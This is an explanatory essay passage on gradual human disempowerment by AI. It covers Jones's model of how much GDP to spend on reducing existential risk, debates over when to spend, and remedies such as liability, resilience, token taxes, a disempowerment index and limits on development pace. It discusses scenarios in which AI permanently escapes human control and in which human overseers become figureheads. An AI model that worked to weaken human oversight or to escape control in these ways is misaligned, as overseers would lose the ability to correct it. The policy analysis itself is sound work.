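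Claims about a point of no return are hard to test because nobody can see one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a stricter standard, under which disempowerment is permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence is left. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet that standard by itself, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the institutions that use them.

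The best time to act depends on how soon the loss of human influence could become permanent. Suppose a fund for protecting that influence earns 5% a year, and each year people learn enough about AI to make every dollar 10% more effective. A dollar saved for a year then does 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155 times as much good as a dollar spent now. If there is a probability q that the loss becomes permanent during that year, the expected figure falls to 1.155 × (1 − q), so waiting is better only if q is below about 13%.

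On Davidad's timetable, q would be around 20% or more, and people should spend the money immediately. If the loss were equally likely in any of the next fifty years, q would start at 2%, and Hanson would be right to wait. Hanson accepts in principle that spending early can be justified. He told AI Impacts that people should weigh the benefits of saving against any unusual chance to influence events early.

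However, the calculation assumes that people learn at the same rate whether or not they fund research. People will gain some of the knowledge Hanson wants to wait for only if someone pays researchers to study the systems already in use.

### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that if a life is valued at about $10 million, as US government agencies do, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

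In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk for a fixed period, normally ten years. At the end of it, either everyone dies or the danger has passed. Spending x reduces the risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. Jones starts with a risk of 1%, half of which money can remove. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. People should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

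| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% (more than $310 billion a year in the US) in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

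This calculation doesn't transfer easily to slow disempowerment, which may leave people alive and rich. Under Jones's formula, spending is justified in the main case only if people value what they would lose at least about a quarter as much as the rest of their lives. If the risk is 10% instead of 1%, about a fortieth is enough. Hanson, who thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants, might value the loss at close to nothing, while Kulveit and colleagues would value it very highly. They could agree on all the economics and still recommend very different budgets. The spending might also have to continue indefinitely, since there may be no date after which human influence is safe.

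People might also understand the danger and accept it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a small chance of killing everyone. People who are already well off would take only a small risk for more consumption. But if the AI also halved death rates, they might accept a risk as high as 25%.

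### Choosing a remedy

Hanson's main remedy is liability. If an AI system could hurt bystanders, its owner should have enough insurance to compensate them. This works well for cars, but not for very large disasters. If an AI failure killed 1% of Americans, or about 3.4 million people, the damage at $10 million a life would be $34 trillion, more than twenty times Anthropic's value when it went public. No company could pay that, so liability would deter it too little. Liability also wouldn't help someone whose vote gradually comes to matter less, because a court couldn't identify who caused the loss or put a price on it.

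In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. Resilience helps most when something visibly breaks, as in a cyberattack on a hospital, and less when AI makes the hospital cheaper and better while its staff forget how to run it. One form of resilience, keeping enough trained people to run essential services without AI, would help in both cases. Someone would have to pay for them every year, even if they were never needed.

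Taxes could replace some of the money that people and governments lose. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Companies already charge customers by the token, so the tax could be a percentage of the price, such as 10%. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would also receive revenue. Cloud computing companies would check the number of tokens. If that check failed, they could use standard rates or inspect the models more closely.

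The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a firm that replaced its staff with AI would pay no tax on that AI. If consumers spent 1% of GDP on AI, a 10% tax would raise 0.1% of GDP. A much larger tax on AI could let a government fund itself without its people's work, as oil states do. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and want governments to pass such taxes while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

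Measuring human influence could show people when to act. Duvenaud has described early work on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" to track how much influence people are losing. Labour's share of income is easy to include, but more direct measures might be how often officials overrule an AI system or how long a ministry could operate without one.

The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz answers that no single group was, but that systems broke down when they failed people badly enough, because they needed people's cooperation. An index would have to measure whether systems still need it. Mowshowitz also asks what anyone would do if the index revealed a problem. A law passed in advance could require action once the index crossed a certain level, before those who benefited from the change were strong enough to prevent it.

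Limits on pace have the most support from AI companies. Amodei wants governments to be able to block risky training runs, and companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the new plan "regulatory capture". The companies' support fits Jones's description of a race whose participants would like to slow down together.

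But these limits apply to building new models, and people could lose a lot of influence to models that already exist. Mowshowitz thinks it would be far harder to stop people from using AI than to pause its development, because every firm and government would have to leave a better tool unused. If rules require human oversight, he expects the overseers to become figureheads who approve decisions they don't understand and lose their jobs if they slow things down. His fallback is to align a very capable AI first and then ask it how people can keep control. He thinks this could work unless someone has already taken an irreversible step, such as making the most powerful systems available to everyone.
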